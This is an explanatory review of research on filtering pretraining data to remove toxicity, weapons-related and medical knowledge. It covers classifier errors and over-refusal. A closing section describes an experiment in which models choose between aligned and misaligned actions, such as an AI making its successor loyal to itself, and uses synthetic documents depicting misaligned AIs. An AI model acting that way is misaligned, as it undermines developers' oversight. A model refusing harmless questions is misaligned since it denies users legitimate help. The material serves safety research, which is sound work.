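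Maini and colleagues also accepted that their chosen combination of classifiers would overestimate the danger of many safe pages, to catch more unsafe ones. They tested their models on 300 harmless requests that sounded harmful and found no loss of helpfulness, although they report a modest increase in refusals in the paper's introduction. An average over 300 requests could easily miss a problem limited to one subject or group.

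Longpre and colleagues' data allow a rough comparison between a crude filter and a better one. C4's blocklist removed 21% of the data and cut toxic output by 25.6%, while Perspective, at a threshold of 0.7, removed 14% and cut toxic output by 23.8%. On the Pile, the blocklist removed 29% of the data, and Perspective removed 19% for about the same effect. In both cases, the blocklist removed about 50% more text for little extra benefit. The comparison favors Perspective, though, because the team also used Perspective to measure toxic output.

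To isolate the effect of classifier error, researchers would need to remove the same harmful pages from two copies of a dataset and vary only which harmless pages are lost. For example, they could remove harmless pages at random from one copy and mostly from a single dialect in the other. If the model trained on the second copy were worse at that dialect, the difference would come from the pattern of errors alone.

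### How far the results carry to larger models

If toxic posts made up 10% of Llama 3.1's 15 trillion training tokens, the model would train on more than 200 times as much 4chan text as Li and colleagues' largest mixture contained. Li and colleagues say that developers should find the right amount by experiment, and they don't recommend a fixed share.

The effects of data choices don't necessarily shrink as models grow. In a separate experiment, Longpre and colleagues found that outdated pretraining data clearly hurt their 1.5-billion-parameter model but had little effect on one with 20 million parameters. Larger models may therefore be more sensitive to some properties of their data, but this result doesn't establish the effect of toxicity filtering.

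Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, measured how a related effect changes over a longer training run. They ended the pretraining of a 1-billion-parameter model with 500 million tokens of either ordinary web text or safety text, made up of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of them. After the first stage of post-training, the two versions refused harmful requests about equally often. DPO training for helpfulness then made both versions refuse less often, but the refusal rate fell by 9.1 percentage points less in the version trained on safety text.

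That advantage fell to 3.0 points when the model had already trained on 504 billion tokens, and to about 0.5 points after 4 trillion. Giving the early model less safety text had a similar effect, which suggests that the text's share of the training data matters more than its absolute amount. A fixed supply of rewritten pages or refusals might therefore have less effect in longer training runs, while the effect of a filter that covers the whole dataset need not fade, because it changes the same share of the text however long training lasts.

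The version with safety text also refused more harmless requests, and a separate classifier detected at most a weak difference in how harmful the two versions' answers were. Counting only refusals, as many safety tests do, would make the safety text look more useful than it was.

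## Filtering weapons-related knowledge: two pretraining experiments

Some developers also filter pretraining data so that a model won't learn facts that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. In August 2025 two teams published experiments comparing models trained with and without such a filter. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, published *Deep Ignorance*, and Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, published *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. In both experiments the filtered models did worse than the unfiltered ones on a test of hazard-related knowledge and about as well on most other tests. But O'Brien's filter probably removed far more harmless pages than hazardous ones, and Anthropic's best-scoring classifier failed to reduce hazardous knowledge when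 the team used it to filter real pages.

### Why the subject is hard to isolate

Text that could help a weapon maker often looks like ordinary science, because people who develop vaccines and treatments study the same organisms and use the same methods. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) points out that hazardous and harmless knowledge in these fields share vocabulary, concepts and causal structures, so keywords can't separate them.

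Facts about a subject also appear in text about related subjects. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes an experiment that treated all of biology as the unwanted subject. A strict filter, which also removed text about medicine, chemistry and the environment, made a model worse at biology than a weak filter that kept this text. The model trained with the weak filter was still learning biology from it. A developer who wants to remove one narrow subject therefore has to accept some leftover knowledge or some damage to related subjects.

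Both of the August 2025 experiments removed whole pages. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi, 2026) found that removing individual tokens damages wanted knowledge less for the same reduction in unwanted knowledge.

### How the Deep Ignorance filter works

O'Brien and colleagues built their filter around WMDP, a public multiple-choice test. Its biology questions cover research topics related to weapons but are not dangerous in themselves. The test's creators had also collected 24,453 papers on those topics and 66,360 on general biology.

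To make a blocklist, the team had Llama 3.3 70B extract specialized terms from 15,231 of the hazard-related papers and check each term's relevance to biological risk. They kept a term if hazard-related papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences, so a listed term could be more common in harmless papers. The final list had 6,178 terms. A random sample of 100 includes "bioinformatics", "inactivated vaccine", "memory b cells" and "immunosuppressive therapies".

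The blocklist flags any page that contains two or more listed terms. In the full pipeline, a classifier then decides whether to remove the page. The classifier is a version of ModernBERT, a small text-reading model, trained on 198,184 documents. Most of the expert-labeled examples were scientific papers, so the team had a language model rewrite some of them as lectures, exams and articles. They also added about 75,000 web pages labeled by Llama 3.3 70B.

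The classifier reads a very long page in chunks and removes the whole page if any chunk scores above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. The team set this very low threshold, and generally erred toward removing too much, to limit how many hazardous pages the filter kept.

They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of DCLM's web text, then on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of scientific papers and instructions. The two main filters differ only in that final stage:

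- **Strong filter:** The blocklist works alone throughout and removes every page it flags. It removed 8.42% of documents in the first stage and 9.36% in the final one.
- **Weak filter:** The blocklist works alone in the first stage, but the classifier reviews flagged documents in the final one, which lowered removals there to 4.96%. The team replaced the removed documents with ones that the blocklist had flagged and the classifier had cleared, to keep the amount of science about the same.

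Even the version that used the classifier in both stages added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

### Which pages the filter wrongly removes

On a test set of scientific papers and rewritten papers, the blocklist had a recall of 98% and a precision of 58%. When O'Brien and colleagues added the web pages that Llama had labeled, recall stayed at 98% and precision fell to 44%. They don't report recall or precision for the second-stage classifier.

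Precision on the web is probably much lower than 44%. Llama labeled roughly 75,000 web pages that the blocklist had already flagged, and classified only 8,538 of them, or 11%, as containing hazard-related knowledge. If those pages are typical, about 89% of the web pages that the strong filter removed were harmless by the team's standard. The filter removed about 35 million of 410 million documents in the first stage, so it would have wrongly removed about 30 million.

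Another of the team's filters gives a similar estimate. In the ICLR conference version of their paper, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) list a model trained with the classifier used in both stages and its threshold raised to 0.5. That filter removed 0.94% of documents in the first stage, about a ninth as many as the blocklist alone. The two estimates aren't independent, because the classifier was trained partly on Llama's labels.

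The 98% recall is also weaker evidence than it looks. The test included only web pages that the blocklist had flagged, so it could not count hazardous pages the blocklist had missed. The figure therefore mostly measures recall on scientific papers and rewrites of them.

O'Brien and colleagues read a small random sample of the documents that the weak filter had removed from the final stage. These had failed both the blocklist and the classifier, yet they included:

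- a news article about oil prices during the Omicron wave of COVID-19
- a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short
- a programmer's question about protecting .NET software from copying
- a set of French translation exercises, one of which mentioned drought monitoring.

The wrongly removed pages were often non-technical writing about the pandemic, so a filter aimed at laboratory knowledge may also remove economic and social history. Most of the removed documents from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange also seemed harmless. The team suspects that the classifier struggled with the translation exercises because it was trained only on English.

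Other removed documents are harder to judge, including a review of whether infections contribute to Crohn's disease and an article about immune cells in lung transplants. Neither is about weapons, but a developer might accept losing such papers to remove virology that uses similar terms. A developer can't use WMDP to decide which medical papers a filter should remove, and O'Brien and colleagues say they did not try to define that boundary.

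### Effects on the models

The team's models each had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on the same number of tokens. The table includes a third filter, which used the classifier in both stages with the low threshold.

| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter | Classifier in both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% | 35.3% |
| WMDP biology, answers scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% | 25.7% |
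| MMLU | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% | 43.9% |
| PIQA | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% | 78.4% |
| LAMBADA | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% | 51.8% |
| HellaSwag | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% | 55.4% |

A model can answer many of the WMDP questions correctly without knowing any biology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for random guessing. For the first row, O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the 405 questions that three other language models had all answered correctly from the options alone. For the second row, they measured the probability the model assigned to each answer without showing it the alternatives. The filtered models did about as well as random guessing on this second version.

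Using the classifier in both stages lowered the two hazard scores almost as much as the strong filter did, even though it returned some flagged pages to the training data. This suggests that many of the blocklist's mistaken removals did little for safety. A model trained on data filtered at a threshold of 0.5 would provide a stronger test, but the team's results table omits it. If that model had done as well, a developer could have achieved the same effect by removing about 1% of pages instead of 8%.

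General benchmark scores barely changed, except on LAMBADA, which asks a model to predict the last word of a passage. The weak filter seems to improve that score by 7 percentage points, but the paper elsewhere reports a score of 51.9% for the unfiltered model, which would shrink the gain to about 2 points. The strong filter's loss of 1.7 points on MMLU is small enough to be noise. If the loss is real, the weakly filtered model may have avoided it because harmless science replaced the removed documents.

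O'Brien and colleagues also tested MMLU's high-school and college biology questions separately and describe the effect on those as minor too. They left virology and medical genetics out of this test because both overlap with WMDP. That makes sense for measuring harmless knowledge, but it excludes the subjects where a medical researcher would be most likely to notice a loss.

Filtering removed facts, but the models could still use those facts when given them. When the team put a paper's abstract in the prompt, the filtered models did well on hazard-related questions about it, so a model with a search tool could make up for much of what it had not learned. The filtered models also resisted retraining on the removed subject much longer than models with the usual post-training safeguards. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) likewise describes filtering as harder to undo than removing knowledge after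 pretraining.

These results look inconsistent with those of Maini and colleagues, whose model became less safe when they removed harmful pages. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the filters were meant to remove different things. Scientific facts are precise and come from a small share of documents, so a model that misses those documents can't easily reconstruct the facts. But a model needs no particular fact to be rude or willing to help with a harmful request. When O'Brien and colleagues tested Maini's models, the filtered one was more likely to comply with harmful requests if the prompt contained examples of compliance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviors.

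### Anthropic's 33% reduction

Chen and colleagues filtered out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered data with the same number of examples. Their hazard test also used questions from WMDP.

Filtering lowered accuracy on that test from 33.7% to 30.8%, a drop of 2.9 percentage points. The team describes this as a 33% relative reduction because it counts only the part of each score above the 25% that guessing would give:

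(30.8 − 25) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 ÷ 8.7 = 0.67.

The filtered model thus kept 67% of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. Measuring from the 25% guessing baseline is reasonable because no filter could be expected to push a model much below it. If we assume that a model either answers a question correctly without guessing or picks one of the four options at random, the unfiltered model answered about 11.6% of the questions without guessing and the filtered model about 7.7%.

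But the unadjusted scores are so close to guessing that small errors in them can change the reduction a lot. Chen and colleagues give each accuracy a margin of 0.4 points. If the two scores were off by that much in opposite directions, the reduction could be as small as 25% or as large as 41%. They also tried several thresholds and report the reduction for the one they selected, which may make the filter look slightly better than it is.

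The same formula allows a rough comparison with *Deep Ignorance*.

| Experiment and test | Without filter | With filter | Loss of advantage over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, WMDP | 33.7% | 30.8% | 33% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, strong filter, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 42% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, weak filter, multiple choice | 43.0% | 34.0% | 50% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, strong filter, answers scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 100% |

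This doesn't establish that O'Brien's filter is better, because the two teams used different models, data and selections of questions, and Chen and colleagues targeted a wider range of weapons. The 100% figure also doesn't mean the model had no relevant knowledge, since it still beat guessing when shown all four options.

### The classifier that did best on synthetic documents

Chen and colleagues had no labeled pages to compare classifiers on, so they generated some. For harmless examples, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer chemistry and biology questions from MMLU. For harmful ones, they had a version of the model trained only to be helpful answer questions from WMDP.

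They built six kinds of classifier, ranging from a list of names associated with weapons to large language models. One method flagged a document if a language model specialized in harmful text predicted it much better than an ordinary one did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions about what to flag, did best on the synthetic documents, with an F1 score of 0.96. A much smaller model trained on labeled examples came second with 0.94.

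Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole dataset, so the team scanned it with the small model and tested whether adding a second classifier would improve the results. Adding the list of names made no consistent difference, perhaps because the small model already caught most of those pages. Adding Sonnet as a second step made the filter worse. The resulting models did not lose hazardous knowledge, and their scores on the hazard test rose slightly.

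Chen and colleagues suggest that the near-perfect classifier made things worse because real pretraining pages differ from the synthetic documents. Each synthetic document was a language model's answer to a single exam question, and the two groups came from different exams. A classifier could separate them well and still be unable to recognize a few relevant paragraphs in a long paper, a patent or a forum discussion. The team also suggests that harm may be too nuanced to specify in a short prompt, whereas the small model could learn it from examples.

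If a second step reviews only the pages that the first step flagged, its errors can return many hazardous pages to the training data. Suppose the small model flags 1,000 pages, of which 300 are hazardous. If Sonnet recognizes 96% of the hazardous ones, it returns only 12 to the training data, but if it recognizes only 40% of them on real pages, it returns 180. This could explain why filtering stopped working, but not why the hazard score rose, which may have been chance.

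Nobody has tested this explanation directly. Chen and colleagues read samples of flagged pages and found that the pages contained the kind of information they wanted to remove. But they were checking precision, and the synthetic documents are more likely to have hidden a problem with recall. A better test would have experts label a random sample of real pages, including ones the small model had not flagged, and compare both classifiers with those labels.

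The *Deep Ignorance* blocklist had an F1 score of 0.61 on the test set that included web pages, yet models trained without the pages it flagged had much less hazard-related knowledge. Recall matters more than precision here because a model may learn a fact from the few pages a filter misses, while removing a random harmless page has little effect. The next section describes a controlled experiment on medical text that measures more directly how much such labeling errors matter.

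Chen and colleagues suggest that developers could also filter out AI research that describes how models might deceive people. Developers would need to test that classifier on realistic pages too.

### What the filters cost legitimate science

O'Brien and colleagues report how many documents they removed and publish examples of their filter's mistakes. Chen and colleagues don't report the share of pages they removed or the size of their models. Readers can therefore compare the two filters' benefits, but not how much harmless text each removed.

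Anthropic's team did test more thoroughly for the most likely side effect, a loss of ordinary science knowledge. They plotted how hazardous knowledge and ordinary chemistry and biology changed together as they moved the threshold. Too strict a filter mainly hurt ordinary science, as one would expect when the subjects overlap. At the selected threshold, they found no significant drop in ordinary science, general knowledge, prose or code. The results for mathematics were noisy, with filtering helping at some thresholds and hurting at others.

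Both teams measured scientific knowledge mostly with multiple-choice exam questions. A model can pass a college biology exam without having learned the literature on vaccine design, and neither experiment tested whether the filtered models were less useful to working researchers. Exam scores can also rise without any gain in knowledge. When O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on deliberately false versions of the hazard-related papers, the models' scores often went up. The team suspects the text made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better.

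A developer who keeps control of a model could make up for some of the knowledge that filtering removes. O'Brien and colleagues propose giving trusted users access to a database of that knowledge, since filtered models can use text that appears in the prompt. *Mark, Don't Erase* describes keeping the hazardous sentences in the training data and placing a special marker before each one. Across five models, this balanced safety and usefulness better than the compared methods that remove knowledge after pretraining or train the model to refuse. The models kept 93% of the original MMLU score.

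### Filters in released models

At least one major developer, OpenAI, has used a weapons filter on models it released. The documentation for its open-weight models, quoted in Fortune (2025), describes filtering out harmful pretraining text, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". OpenAI reused the filters it had built for GPT-4o.

O'Brien and colleagues also cite documents from Google, Meta and Anthropic that mention removing harmful text from pretraining data. None of the documents they cite gives precise details of what or how much the developer removed, or how it measured the effect, so outsiders can't tell whether those filters also remove news about pandemics or papers on transplants.

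The same problem affects specialized models. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left some viral genomes out of its training data. Other researchers later restored some hazardous abilities by training it on such genomes. However, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed without the filter. Measuring that would require training a second, unfiltered version, which is expensive for a large model.

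Anthropic has since become less enthusiastic about filtering. In a later account of its research on dual-use knowledge, it calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces one model with a fixed set of capabilities. Anthropic has also explored training methods that confine such knowledge to a removable part of the network. A developer could then give biologists the complete model and everyone else a version without that part.

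## How much labelling errors matter: an experiment on medical text

The two weapons experiments used different classifiers, data and models, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of a classifier's mistakes. In experiments published in January 2026, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford tested this effect with a single filter that removed medical text from training data. They flipped some of the classifier's labels at random, raising its error rate in controlled steps, and trained new models on the filtered data. Small increases in the error rate made the filter much less effective.

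### Removing medicine and keeping biology

Medicine stood in for weapons-related knowledge. Rathi and Radford could not train models large enough to show dangerous abilities, but small models do learn some medicine. Filtering out medicine also poses a similar difficulty, because the filter has to remove it while leaving biology.

Their definition of medicine follows the topics in three sets of medical exam questions. It includes symptoms, treatments, drugs, human physiology and virology, but excludes public health, psychiatry, pregnancy and childcare. Under this definition, a clinic's page on contraception could be partly medical, because it lists side effects, and partly non-medical, because it gives advice on planning a pregnancy.

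All the training text came from FineWeb-Edu, because even the largest models learned too little medicine from ordinary FineWeb. The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, and each trained on an amount of text suited to its size. Rathi and Radford measured the models' loss on medical articles from PubMed, biology articles from bioRxiv, and articles on unrelated subjects.

### Dropping documents or single tokens

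A document filter keeps or drops a whole page, while a token filter can drop a sentence about insulin from a biography and keep the rest. Rathi and Radford dropped medical tokens in two ways. With masking, the token stays in the input as context for later words, but the model isn't trained to predict it. With removal, the model isn't trained to predict the token either, and a placeholder replaces it in the input.

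A document filter works poorly here because medical text is scattered across many documents. The token classifier labelled at least one token as medical in 77% of documents, but the document classifier flagged only 18%. At least 59% of documents therefore contained some medical text and still passed the document filter. Only about half of the tokens in the flagged documents were medical, so the filter discarded roughly as much non-medical text as medical text.

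To compare the methods, Rathi and Radford trained 521-million-parameter models after removing 3% to 50% of tokens with each filter. When models had the same loss on medical text, those trained with token filtering consistently had a lower loss on biology.

### How they made the labels

A token classifier needs examples with every medical word marked. Rathi and Radford produced these from the internal activity of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognizable subject. One language model described each feature, and another picked out the medical ones. After discarding features with unreliable descriptions, they had 600 medical features.

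A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. Any token next to a medical one then counted too if it activated at least one, and this step repeated until no more tokens qualified. The labels could therefore cover a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter" instead of just "catheter".

Running Gemma over the whole dataset would have cost too much, so Rathi and Radford used its labels to train a smaller classifier. This classifier combines two language models, one reading forwards and the other backwards, because the meaning of a word like "virus" depends on the text on both sides. Its F1 score on FineWeb-Edu pages was 0.894. They trained the document classifier, which has the same design, on Claude Sonnet 4's labels, and its F1 score was 0.941.

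The document classifier's higher score doesn't make it the better one, because deciding whether a page focuses on medicine is a different task from deciding whether each word belongs to a medical passage. The scores also depend on labels from different teachers, and Rathi and Radford acknowledge systematic mistakes in the token labels.

F1 scores are more informative for comparing classifiers on the same task. ModernBERT-large, from the same family as the classifier in the *Deep Ignorance* filter, scored 0.812 on the token task. When Rathi and Radford set each of several token classifiers to remove exactly 20% of tokens, the more accurate classifiers generally made better filters.

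### Effects on the models

Rathi and Radford express the effect of filtering as a compute slowdown. They estimate how much compute a model trained on unfiltered data would need to match the filtered model's medical loss, then divide the filtered model's compute by that amount. At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 7,000-fold for token removal and about 30-fold for document filtering.

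The gap between slowdowns of 7,000 and 30 looks smaller when measured in loss, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. If each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 10%, a slowdown of 7,000 corresponds to a loss about 50% higher than the unfiltered model's, and a slowdown of 30 to a loss about 17% higher.

The 7,000 figure is probably an extrapolation too. When the amount of text grows in proportion to model size, compute grows with the square of model size, so the largest model would have used only about 900 times as much compute as the smallest. An unfiltered model with 1/7,000 of the largest model's compute would be smaller than any in the main series.

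Filtering also had a large effect on question answering. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to guessing. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology but not in other subjects. When asked how adults get botulism, a model trained with masking replied that "Bullying, peer pressure, and social media can all contribute". Claude Sonnet 4 judged fewer such free-form answers correct after token filtering. The paper gives the reduction as a factor of 10 in one place and up to 20 in another.

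Token removal was also the hardest filter to undo. Rathi and Radford compared it with RMU, a method that suppresses knowledge after pretraining. Restoring the largest model's medical knowledge took 13 times as much medical text after token removal as after RMU, and 1.5 times as much after document filtering as after RMU.

Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend in models of up to 5 billion parameters when they removed text on cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They suggest that small models mostly learn general patterns of language, which they can get from any text, while larger models learn more about specific subjects. However, the study's labels were nearly free of error because the researchers built the dataset from separate collections,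 and they ran each experiment only once at the two largest sizes.

### Flipping labels at random

The token classifier disagrees with its teacher's labels on 11% of tokens. To imitate worse classifiers, Rathi and Radford flipped each of its labels with probability *r*, from medical to non-medical or the reverse. A flip usually creates an error, but it corrects one if the original label was wrong. If the classifier's accuracy is *a*, the error rate after flipping is

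1 − *a*(1 − *r*) − *r*(1 − *a*).

With *a* = 0.89 and *r* = 0.10, this is 1 − 0.801 − 0.011 = 0.188. Flipping a tenth of the labels raises the error rate from 11% to 18.8%. Flipping half of them raises it to 50%, which is no better than chance.

A series of models with up to 521 million parameters was trained for each error rate. As the error rate rose, the compute slowdown fell along a power law, steeply at first and then more gradually. Doubling the error rate from 11% to 22% therefore weakens the filter by the same factor as doubling it again to 44%, so a small loss of accuracy matters most when the classifier is already accurate.

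Random flips cause both kinds of error. Suppose that 20% of tokens are medical and the classifier starts out perfect. If 10% of its labels are then flipped, the filter removes non-medical text amounting to 8% of all tokens and keeps medical text amounting to 2%. The wrongly kept tokens probably weaken the filter more, even though there are fewer of them, because the model now trains on a tenth of the medical text instead of none.

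*Beyond Data Filtering* reports an experiment that supports this explanation by varying only the misses. The task was to remove Spanish from a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. When even a few Spanish stories slipped through, the filtered model quickly became better at predicting Spanish. Wrongly removing English stories only left the model with less to train on.

Roland and colleagues tested a much larger gap in the labels. They labelled only half of the training text and treated the rest as harmless, so roughly half of the unwanted text stayed in. The filtered model predicted text on the unwanted subjects as well as an unfiltered model does after 85% of its training.

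Their own method reduced that figure to 60%. It gives each unwanted subject its own module, a small part of the network that developers can switch off later. Once a module has specialized through labeled examples, unlabeled text on the same subject seems to train mainly that module. *Beyond Data Filtering* describes a related method, with which a model learned only as much Spanish from 144 million missed Spanish tokens as it would have from 965,000 in ordinary training. Such methods seem to tolerate missed text much better than filtering does, but they make training more complicated.

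### Lowering the threshold

A developer who can't build a better classifier can lower the threshold of the existing one. The filter then misses less medical text but wrongly removes more of everything else. The table shows an invented example with 1,000 tokens, 200 of them medical.

| | Ordinary threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Medical tokens removed | 180 | 198 |
| Medical tokens wrongly kept | 20 | 2 |
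| Other tokens wrongly removed | 20 | 302 |
| Other tokens kept | 780 | 498 |
| Medical share of the remaining text | 2.5% | 0.4% |

The low threshold cuts the misses by 90% but also discards 38% of the non-medical text. Rathi and Radford argue that this trade-off can be worthwhile for a developer with plenty of compute, because a large enough model can still learn ordinary subjects from the remaining text.

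The experiment tested the idea on models with up to 521 million parameters. As model size grew, stricter filtering brought the results closer to the goal of a high loss on medicine and a low loss on other subjects. At any given size, however, stricter filtering made the models worse at the subjects they were supposed to learn.

Rathi and Radford conclude that even a bad classifier can make a good filter, but their evidence is indirect because they varied the threshold of their best classifier. Lowering the threshold catches medical text that scored just below it but does little to catch medical text that scored far below it.

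A lower threshold would not make up for the random label flips in the other experiment either. If a tenth of the final labels flip, about a tenth of the medical tokens stay in the data even when the classifier flags every token.

A low threshold also removes tokens that score just below the ordinary threshold. These probably come from subjects close to medicine, such as biology, public health and childcare, all of which Rathi and Radford wanted to keep. O'Brien and colleagues' weapons filter similarly removed ordinary news about the pandemic.

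Correcting a filter partway through training recovers only some of the benefit. When Rathi and Radford left the first 40% of training unfiltered, the filter was about ten times less effective.

### Learning from weak labels

For some subjects, a developer may have only rough labels to train a classifier on. Rathi and Radford first tested this by having Claude Sonnet 4 label whole sentences or documents, then gave each token the label of the sentence or document it was in. The resulting token classifiers were only slightly worse at finding medical tokens, and the filters built from them still worked, although they improved less as models grew.

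The experiment then used less accurate labels. A weak classifier, built on a model with only 13 million parameters, labeled new text, and a stronger classifier learned from those labels. The stronger classifier became more accurate than the weak one at classifying tokens, but was consistently worse at classifying documents.

Rathi and Radford don't explain the difference, but the number of examples may be part of it. Their training set had 128,000 documents and 8.2 million labelled tokens, or 64 token labels for every document label. A teacher's scattered mistakes can cancel out across that many examples, but a document classifier has far fewer. Suppose every token in a medical article is labelled medical. The word "the" will then have both labels across the collection, while "catheter" will nearly always have the medical one, so the classifier can learn to ignore "the" and rely on "catheter".

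Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, explain mathematically why scattered errors do little harm to a classifier. With two classes and errors spread evenly over the examples, an ideal classifier still chooses the right class until half of its training labels are wrong. Concentrated errors are much more harmful. On artificial data, the worst error pattern tested significantly reduced a small neural network's accuracy when only 10% or 20% of the labels were wrong.

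Random errors therefore matter more in the classifier's final labels than in the teacher labels. Errors in the teacher labels can average out while the classifier is learning, but every token the classifier wrongly keeps goes straight into the language model's training data.

### Teaching the models to refuse

A developer who removes dangerous knowledge may still want the model to refuse questions about it. Studies of toxicity suggest this could be difficult, since models trained on less toxic text tend to be somewhat worse at recognizing toxicity. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their largest models to refuse everyday health questions and answer general ones, then asking new questions of both kinds.

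| Pretraining data | Refusals of health questions | Refusals of general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Token removal | About twice the unfiltered model's rate | No notable increase |
| Token masking | Slightly below the unfiltered model's rate | Almost none |
| Document filtering | Only slightly more often than general questions | Frequent |

Token removal thus made it easier to teach the model which questions to refuse, whereas document filtering led it to refuse many harmless ones. This over-refusal seems to depend on how the model learns to refuse. When Rathi and Radford trained models to signal a refusal with a single special token instead of a sentence, the document-filtered model rarely refused general questions. Token removal still produced the most refusals of health questions.

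They think a model trained with token removal can recognize medicine as the subject it hasn't trained on. Recognizing toxicity is harder, because toxic text often uses familiar words and differs only in how it uses them. To check this, they trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity. Those classifiers separated medical from non-medical tokens almost as well in filtered models as in the unfiltered one, but were much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease after token filtering. A developer could probably teach such a model to refuse all medical questions, but not to refuse questions about one branch of medicine while trying to answer those about another.

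Unfamiliarity may also explain why document filtering did worse. Most documents that passed the filter still contained some medical words, so medicine would have been less clearly unfamiliar to the model.

### Errors concentrated in one place

Real labeling errors have patterns, unlike the random flips that are convenient for an experiment. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) points out that the chance of an error depends on the particular example as well as its class. Stranisci and colleagues compared sentences about different genders and regions and found that this is also true of pretraining filters.

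Suppose a classifier misses 10% of medical text. If the misses are random, the filter removes 90% of the text on every branch of medicine. If tropical medicine makes up a tenth of the text and all the misses fall on it, the model trains on everything about tropical medicine and nothing about the other branches. Recall is 90% in both cases. For a weapons filter, concentrated misses would be far worse than random ones if they fell on the most dangerous subject.

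Random flips also break up passages that a real classifier would leave whole because it didn't recognize them as medical. If each medical token has an independent 10% chance of staying, a five-token phrase has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of surviving token removal intact. The flips may therefore understate what a model learns from the same number of real misses.

The experiment is even less informative about dialect or informal writing. About three-quarters of the classifier's training documents were academic papers, and its test pages came from FineWeb-Edu, whose filter selects for formal prose. The classifier could be much worse at recognizing medical advice in African American English or in a patient's forum post.

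Concentrated errors could also affect refusals. If a model learns to refuse questions on unfamiliar subjects, and the filter has wrongly removed most of the harmless text in some dialect or subfield, the model might also refuse harmless questions in that dialect or about that subfield. Random flips remove too little of any one harmless subject to make it unfamiliar.

A direct test would leave the same amount of medical text in two copies of the dataset and train a model on each. The remaining text would be spread across all branches of medicine in one copy and come entirely from neurology in the other. The test would then compare the two models on neurology and on the rest of medicine.

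## Text about AI and politics: evidence on model values

Developers filter out weapons-related text to keep models from learning the facts in it. A filter could also change how a model behaves and which opinions it expresses, because a model learns from pretraining what people tend to write as well as what is true. Researchers have looked for such effects in text about AI and politics. One team has trained models with and without a filter for text about AI, while most of the evidence on politics comes from audits.

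### A filter for text about AI

The web has a lot of writing about AI systems that deceive or attack people, from science fiction to technical AI safety research. A model trained on this text may behave similarly when a prompt tells it that it is an AI. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) calls this "self-fulfilling misalignment", where a misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers don't want.

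To test the idea, they trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens from DCLM's dataset, then on 50 billion tokens of longer, more carefully chosen text. They trained one model on all of this text and another on a version without most of the pages about AI.

The filter is a blocklist. Some terms are enough to flag a page on their own, including the names of AI companies ("OpenAI"), fictional machines ("HAL 9000") and technical terms ("LLM", "transformer"). A word for an intelligent machine, such as "robot", flags a page only if the page also contains a word from one of several lists of mostly negative terms, such as "kills" or "dangerous". The two words can be anywhere on the page. The blocklist flagged 9.30% of pretraining documents and 7.88% of those in the later stage.

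To measure behavior, the team had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions, each with a situation and two possible actions, one of them misaligned. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. Of the questions, 2,671 draw on articles and podcasts about AI safety, and 1,503 draw on a textbook.

The team also trained models with synthetic documents about AIs facing such choices, which made up about 1% of the training text. The AI takes the misaligned action in one set of documents and the aligned action in the other. Both sets include imitation research papers, news articles, lectures and science fiction. The team based all the documents on the article questions, so the textbook questions test whether the effect extends to situations the documents weren't written for.

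The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. After post-training, the rate depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation, so the last two columns give the range across four versions of those instructions.

| Pretraining data | Articles, before post-training | Textbook, before post-training | Articles, after post-training | Textbook, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
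| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34–41% | 29–39% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28–33% | 23–27% |
| Unfiltered, with misaligned-AI documents | 51% | 40% | 21–27% | 15–19% |
| Unfiltered, with aligned-AI documents | 9% | 6% | 9–14% | 7–11% |
| Filtered, with aligned-AI documents | 4% | 4% | 7–16% | 6–13% |

Filtering cut the rate of misaligned choices substantially, but adding documents about well-behaved AIs to the unfiltered data cut it much more. Once those documents were added, filtering helped only slightly, and most of that benefit disappeared after post-training. The variety of the documents may matter, since purely fictional stories about virtuous AIs worked much less well when Tice and colleagues added them instead, in the later stage of training.

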